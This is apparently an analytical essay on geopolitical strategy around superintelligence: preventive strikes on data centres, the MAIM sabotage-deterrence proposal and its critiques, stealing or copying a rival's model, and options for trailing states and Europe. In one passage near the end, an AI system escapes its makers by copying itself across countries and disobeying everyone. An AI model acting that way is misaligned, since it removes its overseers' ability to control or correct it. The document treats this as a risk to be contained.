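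Planning for an attack may make officials less likely to act on a rumour, because they will have studied the evidence and the risks beforehand. But if Beijing learned of a list of Chinese targets, the list would look like preparation for war.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers and called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres over how China might use them in future. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) put his word "reckless" in its headline. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing such attacks openly poisons the atmosphere. It also argued that technological competition is no reason to declare war, and that China wants military AI to remain under human control.

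The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce an international ban on building superintelligence. His ban would apply to every country, whereas Stokes considers strikes to stop China from getting AGI first while the United States continues its own work.

### Data centres as targets

Data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. According to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, a company may train a model on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and a single training run could soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. An attacker could hit the buildings, the power stations or the lines between them.

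Damaging a few buildings wouldn't necessarily stop a national project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying the main cluster before training ends could delay the rival by months or years, but after training, engineers could keep copies of the weights in many places and run them on whatever chips survived. If a government waited for proof that its rival had superintelligence, bombing the rival's data centres might therefore no longer eliminate it.

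In March 2026 Iran reportedly bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that a state at war may treat commercial data centres as targets, even in a third country. They are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's project, because the conflict was already under way and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

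Armed forces increasingly rely on data centres, which gives an enemy another reason to attack these sites. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that the Pentagon needs data infrastructure to connect its missiles, aircraft, drones and defences (Fortune, May 2026). If he is right, an enemy might bomb a data centre to weaken US forces even if nobody was building AGI inside. The same buildings could also serve hospitals and banks, so a limited strike could do far more harm than the attacker intended.

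### How to avert an attack

Karl Mueller's chapter in Perry World House's collection describes three ways a state can protect its AI project. It can make an attack less likely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or give its rival less reason to attack. In the invented case, Norland could use any of them to make waiting the better choice for Sarvia.

**Protection** means hardening buildings, hiding facilities and making the project better able to recover. If Norland cut the chance of a successful attack from 0.7 to less than 0.625, Sarvia would do better to wait for the best available settlement. Clark quotes RAND's advice to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Dispersal would probably make training slower and more expensive, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. The transition could also be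 dangerous, because if Sarvia learned that Norland was about to move its project underground, it might attack before the move.

**Threatened retaliation** would deter Sarvia only if it raised Sarvia's cost of attacking now from 0.1 to more than 0.25. A large missile strike would leave little doubt about who was responsible, and a nuclear power could threaten a frightening response. Mueller considers limited or deniable attacks, such as hacking, sabotage and assassination, harder to deter. A victim that can't identify the attacker can't reliably punish it. Even if the victim knew who had disabled a cooling system, a threat of nuclear retaliation would be hard to believe.

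These difficulties make covert attack more tempting than bombing. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope to base stable deterrence on such sabotage. But a covert attack is safer only while both sides understand what has happened. The victim might mistake an accident for sabotage, or a small intrusion for the start of a larger attack.

**Reassurance** addresses the commitment problem. If Norland could bind itself to leave Sarvia more than 0.3 of the strait's value in the second period, Sarvia would have no reason to fight. Mueller lists inducements that could make peace more attractive than an attack, including greater transparency and agreements to share technology.

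*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might convince adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their existence even if it gained a decisive advantage. Even partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war, especially if the rival expects to catch up eventually. But if American leaders really intended to use their advantage against the rival, efforts to reassure it would probably not fully succeed.

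The three approaches can also interfere with each other. Hiding a laboratory protects it from bombs but makes it harder to show that nobody there is building a weapon. Opening it to foreign inspectors could reassure a rival but also show the rival where to strike. Sharing technology would make a sudden shift in power less likely, but the leading state would have to give up part of its lead. In the United States, the companies that own the technology would have to agree to share it, or the government would have to compel them.

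## Can the threat of sabotage keep everyone from building it?

Rival states that can't agree to share their technology might still hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. This proposed form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Such threats could probably delay one very large project, but they are much less likely to stop gradual progress at many sites. Carrying them out could also start a war between nuclear powers.

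### How the threat would work

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. They consider a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and might be able to dominate everyone else. Either prospect gives the state a reason to sabotage the project, and a rival that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

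They think great powers are already in this position. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, point out that intelligence services and military hackers routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. Leading AI projects also make good targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

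Delaney distinguishes two claims. The first is a prediction that sabotage, or the fear of it, will keep any one state from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability, because slow progress under threat is the safest route available. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the world would be safer without the threats.

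The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. spying on the rival's project
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical strikes on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI

Starting with a mild measure gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that is enough. It can also make later threats more believable, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

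To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways a rival could take for a drastic escalation. In effect, each state would make itself easier for its rival to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each open to the other's missiles.

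### Compared with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM fails four of them and may fail the other three. The table covers the most important differences.

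| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| Whether rivals can see the trigger | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Rivals can count chips and buildings but may miss a new method or a secret site |
| Whether the threat is credible | The victim has already suffered an attack and may have little left to lose | The saboteur attacks first and risks retaliation |
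| Whether the target can recover | Not for a very long time after a large nuclear strike | Often within months, using saved copies and other chips |
| What happens if deterrence fails | Nuclear war | A delayed project, a war, a dominant rival or an AI that nobody controls |

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of second-strike capability, because it depends on a constant threat to strike first. The target could also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that the chance of American dominance was a smaller risk than a nuclear response.

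Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ, but they think critics exaggerate the importance of the difference. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, where the attack comes before the target has the weapon. They argue that MAIM doesn't need a surviving arsenal for retaliation. The victim doesn't need to identify the attacker either, since the risk of losing a project can deter a state whoever might destroy it. They also argue that MAIM has to last only some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

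The point about identifying the attacker is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder, however. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early sabotage can tell a rival it has crossed a line, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send that warning. Suppose Sarvia secretly spoils one of Norland's training runs and Norland's engineers blame a faulty cooling system. Norland has lost some time but has learned nothing about what Sarvia will tolerate. If the engineers blame a third country, Norland may retaliate against the wrong state.

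MAIM could survive more failures than nuclear deterrence, because a spoiled training run might delay its owner by a few weeks, while a single large nuclear exchange would be a catastrophe. The most dangerous failure would be a breakthrough that rivals missed. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.

### Where is the red line?

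Deterrence works best when a state knows what it must not do. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, the point at which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They agree that a vaguer threshold such as "AGI" wouldn't work.

MIRI thinks this line comes dangerously late. A system that can do most programming by itself is already close to one that can do AI research, so a state could move quickly from permitted work to forbidden work. Laboratories can't easily avoid approaching the line, because training a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model after training, so even a careful test at the end of training might underestimate it. A state could exploit these problems through "salami slicing", taking steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack.

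In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments could also clarify the line through regular talks. As for speed, most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider plenty of time to interfere.

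But the automation of research is gradual, whereas a nationwide blackout is sudden and obvious. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's model research tasks by August 2026, and it isn't obvious whether Beijing should act at half, at 90% or only when human supervision ends. That figure is public, but a laboratory that feared sabotage would have good reason to stop releasing such numbers. An ambiguous threshold for sabotage might discourage an open sprint to superintelligence, but it would do less to discourage a laboratory from automating a little more of its work each month.

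### How much could a rival see?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways poor intelligence could undermine MAIM. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project. Or it might track China's chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials even though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years.

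Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular because a state needs good information to make a believable threat against the right project, and inspections would provide that information only after the threat had worked. The state could instead threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but other states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

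The access a state uses to spy on a rival's progress may also let it steal the rival's model. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. That might reassure the thief, but the victim would have more reason to lock its rivals out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be frightened anyway. But false alarms are likely when dangerous projects are rare, and a policy of sabotage makes each one more dangerous. If a rival bought chips for a cloud service, a government without such a policy might waste money on its own project, while a government committed to sabotage might attack the service.

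### Could sabotage do enough damage?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, raised some of the earliest objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They doubted that either superpower could hit the hundreds of targets involved without nuclear weapons. They also argued that even a credible threat might not work, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage ends up roughly where successful sabotage would have left it.

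MIRI expects covert attacks to cause delays at most. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Large projects may also use several kinds of hardware, run by different organisations. Operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of the chips in a cluster and training slowed in proportion, a 90-day run would take about 11 days longer.

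MIRI reports that American and Chinese teams in AI war games often sabotage each other covertly, and both continue developing AI more slowly. The MIRI author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. War games are weak evidence about real sabotage because their designers choose how well each attack works.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A determined state would have to divert money from research to defences. If its rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions before they took more serious steps.

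The RAND researchers' second objection also has a better answer. A state that stopped short of fully automated research could still sell AI services and use AI in its factories and hospitals. It might lose all of that in a successful attack on its data centres. The state therefore loses less by obeying the threat than by defying it, provided the forbidden activity is narrow. But leaders who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept a high risk of losing their data centres, and a delay of some months wouldn't do much to deter them.

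Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 offers some evidence of the damage a physical attack can do. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that drones hit two sites directly and knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take months, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). An attacker may not need to hit the computers. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy as saying that destroying some of the cooling equipment can take a whole site offline.

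These facts support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are fragile. But Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes. A laboratory with enough chips elsewhere could do something similar, although a large training run is harder to move than a banking app because it needs so many closely connected chips.

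RUSI, a British defence institute, also thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. Iran evidently attacked anyway, which is a bad sign for a system that depends on hitting only dangerous projects. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* adds that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month. Because these attacks happened in wartime, they are better evidence of whether an attacker can disable a data centre than of whether the threat would deter anyone in peacetime.

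### Racing, hiding and better defences

A laboratory that feared sabotage could try to finish before an attack, or it could hide its work. Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's work so intensely that misreadings became very likely. AI Frontiers describes how such mistrust could escalate. If China believes the United States will attack once China is close to superintelligence, it has a reason to attack American projects first. It might also spread false information to appear further behind than it is, and American officials who discovered this would trust their other evidence less.

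Hendrycks and Khoja think that hiding and hardening a project would at least slow it down. They also argue that a state that rejected inspections and kept strengthening its defences, despite repeated warnings, would reveal its hostile intentions. The first point is fair, since concrete and guards cost money and moving a cluster takes time. The second was more persuasive before March 2026. After the attacks in the Gulf, the former White House official Chris McGuire suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. A company that protects a data centre from drones may only want its customers' payments to go through, so Beijing couldn't safely infer that the company was hiding a bid for dominance.

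Better defences could also remove the less dangerous options for sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that laboratories might use large numbers of AIs to find and fix their own security flaws, and that better surveillance might keep saboteurs out. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, only missile strikes would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way there, and the conflict could become nuclear.

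This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid provocative hardening. Delaney goes further, and his list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. That is a lot to ask of a company, because a laboratory that left itself open to Chinese sabotage would also be open to criminals and to any state that wanted to copy its weights. Most laboratories will probably improve their security whatever happens to MAIM, so the milder forms of sabotage may become less reliable as the stakes rise. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that verification could eventually supplement spying and sabotage, but the rivals would have to agree to it in time.

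### One large run or many small steps

MAIM looks most promising against a single large training run. Suppose Norland is training a superintelligent system on one enormous cluster and needs another three months. Sarvia knows where the cluster is and can see how much electricity it uses. It warns Norland in private, then tries covert sabotage, and finally disables the cooling system. Norland still has a saved copy of the half-trained model, but it has no other cluster large enough to continue. If repairs take six months, both governments have that time to negotiate, and Sarvia can use it to catch up.

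Even here, Sarvia has to act before training ends and keep Norland from retaliating. Destroying one remote data centre might be less provocative than bombing a city, but it would still be an attack on Norland's territory.

Now suppose Norland has no decisive run. Its companies improve their models every month at 40 sites, partly by finding better methods. If Sarvia attacked all 40 and had an 80% chance of disabling each one, about eight would survive, leaving Norland with about a fifth of its compute. Three months of work that depended only on compute would then take about fifteen. The attack would slow Norland even though some sites survived, whereas a disarming nuclear strike fails if even a few weapons survive. But nobody would mistake an attack on 40 sites for a limited warning. If Sarvia covertly disabled only four sites, Norland would lose just a tenth of its compute.

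Norland would also keep its researchers and everything they had learned. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could slow AI but probably not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the need for huge clusters. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, Norland's eight remaining sites could do the work of the original 40 after a little over two years.

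Progress in 2026 has features of both cases. Leading laboratories still depend on very large clusters, but several companies are advancing at the same time and have automated more of their research in stages. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. Instead of MAIM, he proposes mutual pledges not to attack AI projects, better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, a society that can withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller also prefer resilience to mutual vulnerability.

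Delaney has estimated the chance that MAIM will restrain the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The first two alone give 42%, so by his estimates China is considerably more likely to carry out serious sabotage than to make the United States back down by doing so. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that restraint depends on all three steps happening.

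MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and would have more time to respond. But a state that respected such a line would have to give up some of the ordinary benefits of advanced AI as well as superintelligence. It would have less to lose by defying the threat, and its rivals would probably have to offer it something in return.

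## What could a state do once a rival has it?

A government might try sabotage or attack and fail, or decide against both, and then learn that a rival's superintelligent system is already running. The government could still steal the system, hurry to build its own, protect its weapons and networks, turn to allies, bargain, or accept the rival's lead. Protection is useful in almost any case. The value of the other options depends on how far ahead the rival is and whether it controls the system. Most of them also work much better with preparation. Mitre told senators in 2025 that Washington should have plans ready for China getting ahead and for a loss of control.

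### Copying or stealing the system

Stokes's report for CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft means taking the files or methods, while reverse engineering means studying what the system does and working out how to build one like it.

In testimony to the US-China Commission, Lohn (2026) listed what China might want to steal from American companies: model weights, algorithms, the tacit knowledge needed for training, and chips. An American thief would want the same things from China. Weights give the fastest result, because a thief with suitable chips could have a copy running within days. Algorithms would help the thief train a successor. Tacit knowledge is the hardest to take without recruiting the engineers, because they pick it up by experience and rarely write it down.

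Stealing a rival's superintelligence would probably help the United States more than China, because American laboratories have far more chips for running copies of it. This advantage would be smaller if China had got ahead by closing the gap in chips.

Reverse engineering is slower and needs something to study. An article in Lawfare argued that AI knowledge is "leaky" and that competitors rapidly copy, distil and reverse engineer it. This has been true of models that outsiders can use, but a government that kept its superintelligence on an isolated network would give its rivals no outputs to learn from. Lohn similarly argued in April 2026 that because China couldn't try Anthropic's Mythos, it would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

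An attempt to steal the model could easily fail, since a superintelligent system might guard its owner's network better than any human team. A successful thief would soon fall behind again without the methods for improving the model. The copy could also be misaligned, or the owner could have planted a flawed version for spies to find. Sarvia's generals ran their stolen copy before anyone knew whether it followed instructions. Testing it first on an isolated network would have used up some of the time they had saved.

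### A crash programme

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, helped by spies and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. A state trailing in AI might need only months to catch up, judging by the short lag between Chinese and American models. But Chinese developers could use and study many of those American models, which might not be possible with a secret superintelligence.

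A crash programme needs chips, electricity and skilled people. A government could move existing chips from commercial services to research within weeks if it had the legal power, but new power stations take years to build. As for skilled people, LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most of the expertise the United States would need in an AI security crisis is outside the government, whose own teams are typically small and overextended.

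The programme may not close the gap if the leader's system speeds up the leader's own research. Suppose the follower works at one and a half times the old rate, while the leader works at double. After a year the follower has done 18 months of work at the old rate and the leader has done 24, so the gap has grown by six months of work. The follower would also be tempted to skip safety tests to save time, and could end up with an uncontrolled system while the leader's remains under control.

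A state might choose to stay second. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China could be content to let Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results by spying, and rely on being better at applying the technology. This "fast follower" strategy works only if the leader doesn't gain a decisive advantage in its first months with the technology.

### Hardening nuclear forces and networks

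A nuclear power that can still retaliate can refuse demands that threaten its survival, so it should protect its nuclear forces first. It could send more submarines to sea and disconnect command systems from outside networks within days or weeks, but replacing submarines or warheads would take far too long.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three authors associated with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, doubts that modifying present systems would fix every weakness AI might find. It suggests preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that a rival would have to defeat all of them at once. Some weapons that the United States developed but chose not to deploy don't share the weaknesses of its present forces. The authors concede that this approach could start a destabilising arms race, and a sudden dispersal of nuclear forces could also look like preparation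 for a first strike.

A state would have to defend its networks at a speed that people may not be able to match. Breaking Defense reported on a US Army exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies, set during an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027. The adversary used AI to attack repeatedly, adapting to the Army's defences arguably faster than a human defender could follow. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept a different degree of human involvement in wartime. A state whose AI is slightly worse than its rival's could still use it to find and repair many of the flaws in its own networks.

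Mueller identifies two drawbacks of physical and digital protection. A state bears most of the burden in advance, partly through slower work, and an attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected. Some attacks on AI projects, like some on hospitals or power grids, also take so few resources that a rival might try them even with a small chance of success.

### Allies, bargaining and acceptance

Allies could pool chips, researchers, intelligence and money. Washington would probably benefit most from allied companies in the chip supply chain, especially the Netherlands' ASML and Taiwan's TSMC. Allies' data centres would add less. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at only 5%.

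Allies could share warnings and software fixes within days. A joint laboratory would take much longer, because governments would have to agree on who pays, who can see the model's weights and who decides how to use the system. The leading state could also offer each ally a separate deal, such as cheap access to its AI in return for leaving the group.

**Bargaining from weakness** requires having something the leading state wants. The weaker state could offer trade, raw materials or help preventing terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. As Fearon argues, its nuclear weapons would help it resist extortion over vital interests. A nuclear threat would be believable if the leading state demanded territory, but hardly believable if it demanded lower tariffs.

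A trailing state should ask early for specific limits, such as no AI-directed cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Talks can begin within hours if a channel exists, and delay usually favours the leading state, as it favoured Norland in the dispute over the strait. The trailing state also needs a way to respond if the leading state breaks its word.

**Accepting the rival's lead** is cheaper and can start immediately. The state keeps its nuclear deterrent, buys or copies useful products, and concentrates on using AI well. RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that a durable strategy depends less on how a country develops models than on how it deploys them and on the society around them. Acceptance goes wrong if the lead keeps compounding, or if the leader can switch off services that the follower's hospitals and factories depend on.

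### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published for RAND in April 2026, draws on the changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The name recalls the nuclear strategists' term for absorbing a first strike and still being able to retaliate.

The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI companies, data centres and supporting systems more resilient, so that an attack would be less tempting and less disruptive, and it would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The strategy aims to deter war, keep American progress going and leave future leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

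Suppose Norland's AI designs a new kind of drone swarm every 12 months, and Sarvia needs nine months to field a defence against each one. Sarvia is then exposed three-quarters of the time. It can reduce its exposure by speeding up warning, design and production, even without a system as good as Norland's. But if Norland brings out a new weapon every six months and Sarvia still takes nine to respond, Sarvia will always face at least one weapon it can't counter.

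Michael Mazarr makes a similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. It depends on progress being gradual and uneven. If gains come slowly in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, as he expects, a state could be behind in one field without being helpless in all of them. Mazarr also wants the United States to prepare to operate with damaged systems and to keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape it.

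*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), published on an anonymous blog, critiques Rideout directly. The source carries little authority, but its arguments can be judged on their merits. Its most serious argument is that a system that keeps improving itself could move too fast for anyone to follow, so riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. The drone example shows how this could happen without a single decisive weapon.

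The blog also argues that Rideout criticises other strategies for assuming that states can detect a rival's approach to AGI, yet itself relies on spotting dangerous military uses early. This objection is only partly convincing, because a new missile needs test flights that satellites can see, while a secret training run may look like ordinary computing. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which a government might not see until they are used.

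Beijing might also see hardened data centres as preparation for a confrontation, and duplicate sites would use money and chips that could go into research. Both problems are real, though they apply to most forms of protection. Rideout seems to offer good protection against a lead of months, and against accidents and smaller attacks that could occur whoever is ahead, but much less against a lead that doubles every few months.

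### Could the leader make its promises believable?

The leading state also has reason to reduce other countries' fear, because frightened rivals might attack it or build AI recklessly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest call a threat to an adversary's survival "trampling" and look for ways the United States could convincingly rule it out. This restraint doesn't require the United States to stop developing AI or give up its lead.

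They describe two kinds of evidence. A costly signal is an action that involves a real or possible cost, such as mobilising troops to show resolve in a crisis. A foreclosure guarantee makes trampling difficult or impossible, whatever the leaders later want.

A public promise is the simplest way for a dominant state to make its assurances more credible. If the US president vows to respect other countries' sovereignty, breaking the vow could damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.

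Patell and Guest identify two deeper problems. First, a fixed penalty matters less to a state as it grows more powerful. If Norland would forfeit a sum equal to 3% of its annual output for breaking its promise, and AI then made its economy ten times as large, that sum would be only 0.3% of its output. Second, governments and their aims change. Even if each of the next five Norlandian governments had a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all five would keep it would be only 59%.

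Some of the measures Patell and Guest discuss would need no major technical breakthrough. The United States could use diplomacy, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, and change its rules on war powers, secret programmes and the internal use of AI. Hardware mechanisms might keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. A written rule for a model would be weak evidence by itself, because the model's owner could secretly retrain it, so Beijing would need to know which version the Pentagon was using. Patell and Guest also consider more speculative mechanisms, including escrow, in which a third party holds something of value until the parties meet agreed conditions.

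Promises would have to cover American companies as well as the government, because Beijing may not believe that a private laboratory is acting alone. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power.

Reassurance needn't be perfect if the adversary is unsure about the threat. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain that advantage, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk of destruction is 12.5%. If reassurance lowers the last probability to 20%, the overall risk falls to 5%, which might be too low to justify a war.

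After the United States has succeeded, Beijing might put the first two figures at 90%. The risk would then be about 16% even with reassurance, which is higher than the original risk without it. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is hardest to make credible when American dominance is certain, although several strong measures combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough.

If China were ahead, Americans would find its promises at least as hard to trust. China has fewer domestic institutions that could expose or punish a broken promise, so foreclosure guarantees would matter more. Whichever country is ahead, how it uses its new power will probably persuade others more than what it says. For example, leaving a weaker neighbour alone during a dispute would be better evidence than a speech, though it wouldn't guarantee how the next government would behave.

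### Four facts that change the response

| Question about the rival | If the answer is less alarming | If the answer is more alarming |
|---|---|---|
| How large is its lead? | A few months: defend and catch up | Several years: preserve retaliation and bargain |
| How fast is the lead growing? | Steady or shrinking: avoid rash moves | Growing quickly: seek a settlement early and protect what can survive |
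| Is it using the system aggressively? | Mostly for science and business: trade, copy and keep watch | For coercion or attack: work with allies and threaten retaliation |
| Does it control the system? | Yes: deal with its government | No: help its government contain the system |

The answers to the first two questions can suggest different levels of danger. A two-year lead that is shrinking may be less dangerous than a two-month lead that is about to grow very fast. Aggression also matters separately from the size of the lead, since an aggressive state could immediately use even a small lead against a neighbour without nuclear weapons.

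Suppose American intelligence finds that China has a superintelligent system, that Chinese engineers can stop and correct it, and that the United States is six months behind. The United States' first task would be to get through those six months without a war or a crippling attack. It could protect its nuclear command systems in the first days and use its best AI models to repair military and civilian networks over the following weeks. It could also warn China that attacking those command systems would risk nuclear war.

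American laboratories could pool their chips and study anything that intelligence agencies obtained. If both countries keep the same pace, the United States should have a system comparable to China's current one in half a year, though China would have a better one by then. Bombing Chinese data centres would be a poor choice this late, and China would have the better system for planning its retaliation.

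This plan would need to change if the lead grew to a year by the summer, or if China began to blockade Taiwan. A growing lead would make an early settlement more valuable than another attempt to catch up. A blockade would make allied military support urgent, and Washington would have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept for a partner.

**A system that has escaped its makers.** Suppose the Chinese system has copied itself to computers in several countries and no longer obeys anyone. Stealing it to use it would be one of the worst responses, because that could give it another network to spread through. A crash programme might create a second uncontrolled system. Threatening Beijing wouldn't help either, and the Los Alamos paper warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten.

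The United States would need information that only the system's makers had: how they trained it, which computers it could run on and what it had done before it escaped. The two governments could then isolate infected data centres, warn other countries and restore essential services by hand. They would also need to agree quickly that neither would treat the system's cyberattacks as acts of war.

Beijing might hide the escape for fear that rivals would exploit its weakness. It would therefore be useful for the United States to promise, well before any accident, to help and not to attack. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if rival powers are stable enough to build the conditions for it.

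In the first days, Washington might not know which of the two cases it faced. Protecting its networks and calling Beijing would make sense in both, but using a stolen copy could be disastrous in the second.

### What could Europe and smaller powers do?

Most countries would be behind whichever superpower came first. Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and they think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They warn that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. In 2025, they found that European companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe's main sources of leverage gave it limited influence.

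They recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled partly on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and strengthen international stability. This would be a modest first step, because Europe would still have to carry out the report's recommendations.

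Complete independence looks unrealistic, and RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid AI progress will frustrate attempts to achieve it. European governments could still make dependence less dangerous by buying from more than one supplier and keeping enough computers within their borders to run open-weight models in hospitals and public offices. If a foreign government then cut off access to its best model, these services would get worse but keep running.

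Europe's best-known source of technical leverage is ASML's chipmaking machinery. Withholding new machines or spare parts could slow the growth of a leader's computing power, but it wouldn't disable chips the leader already had, and the leader might retaliate. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, so by Fearon's argument they are better protected from conquest than Germany or Canada, which rely on allies.

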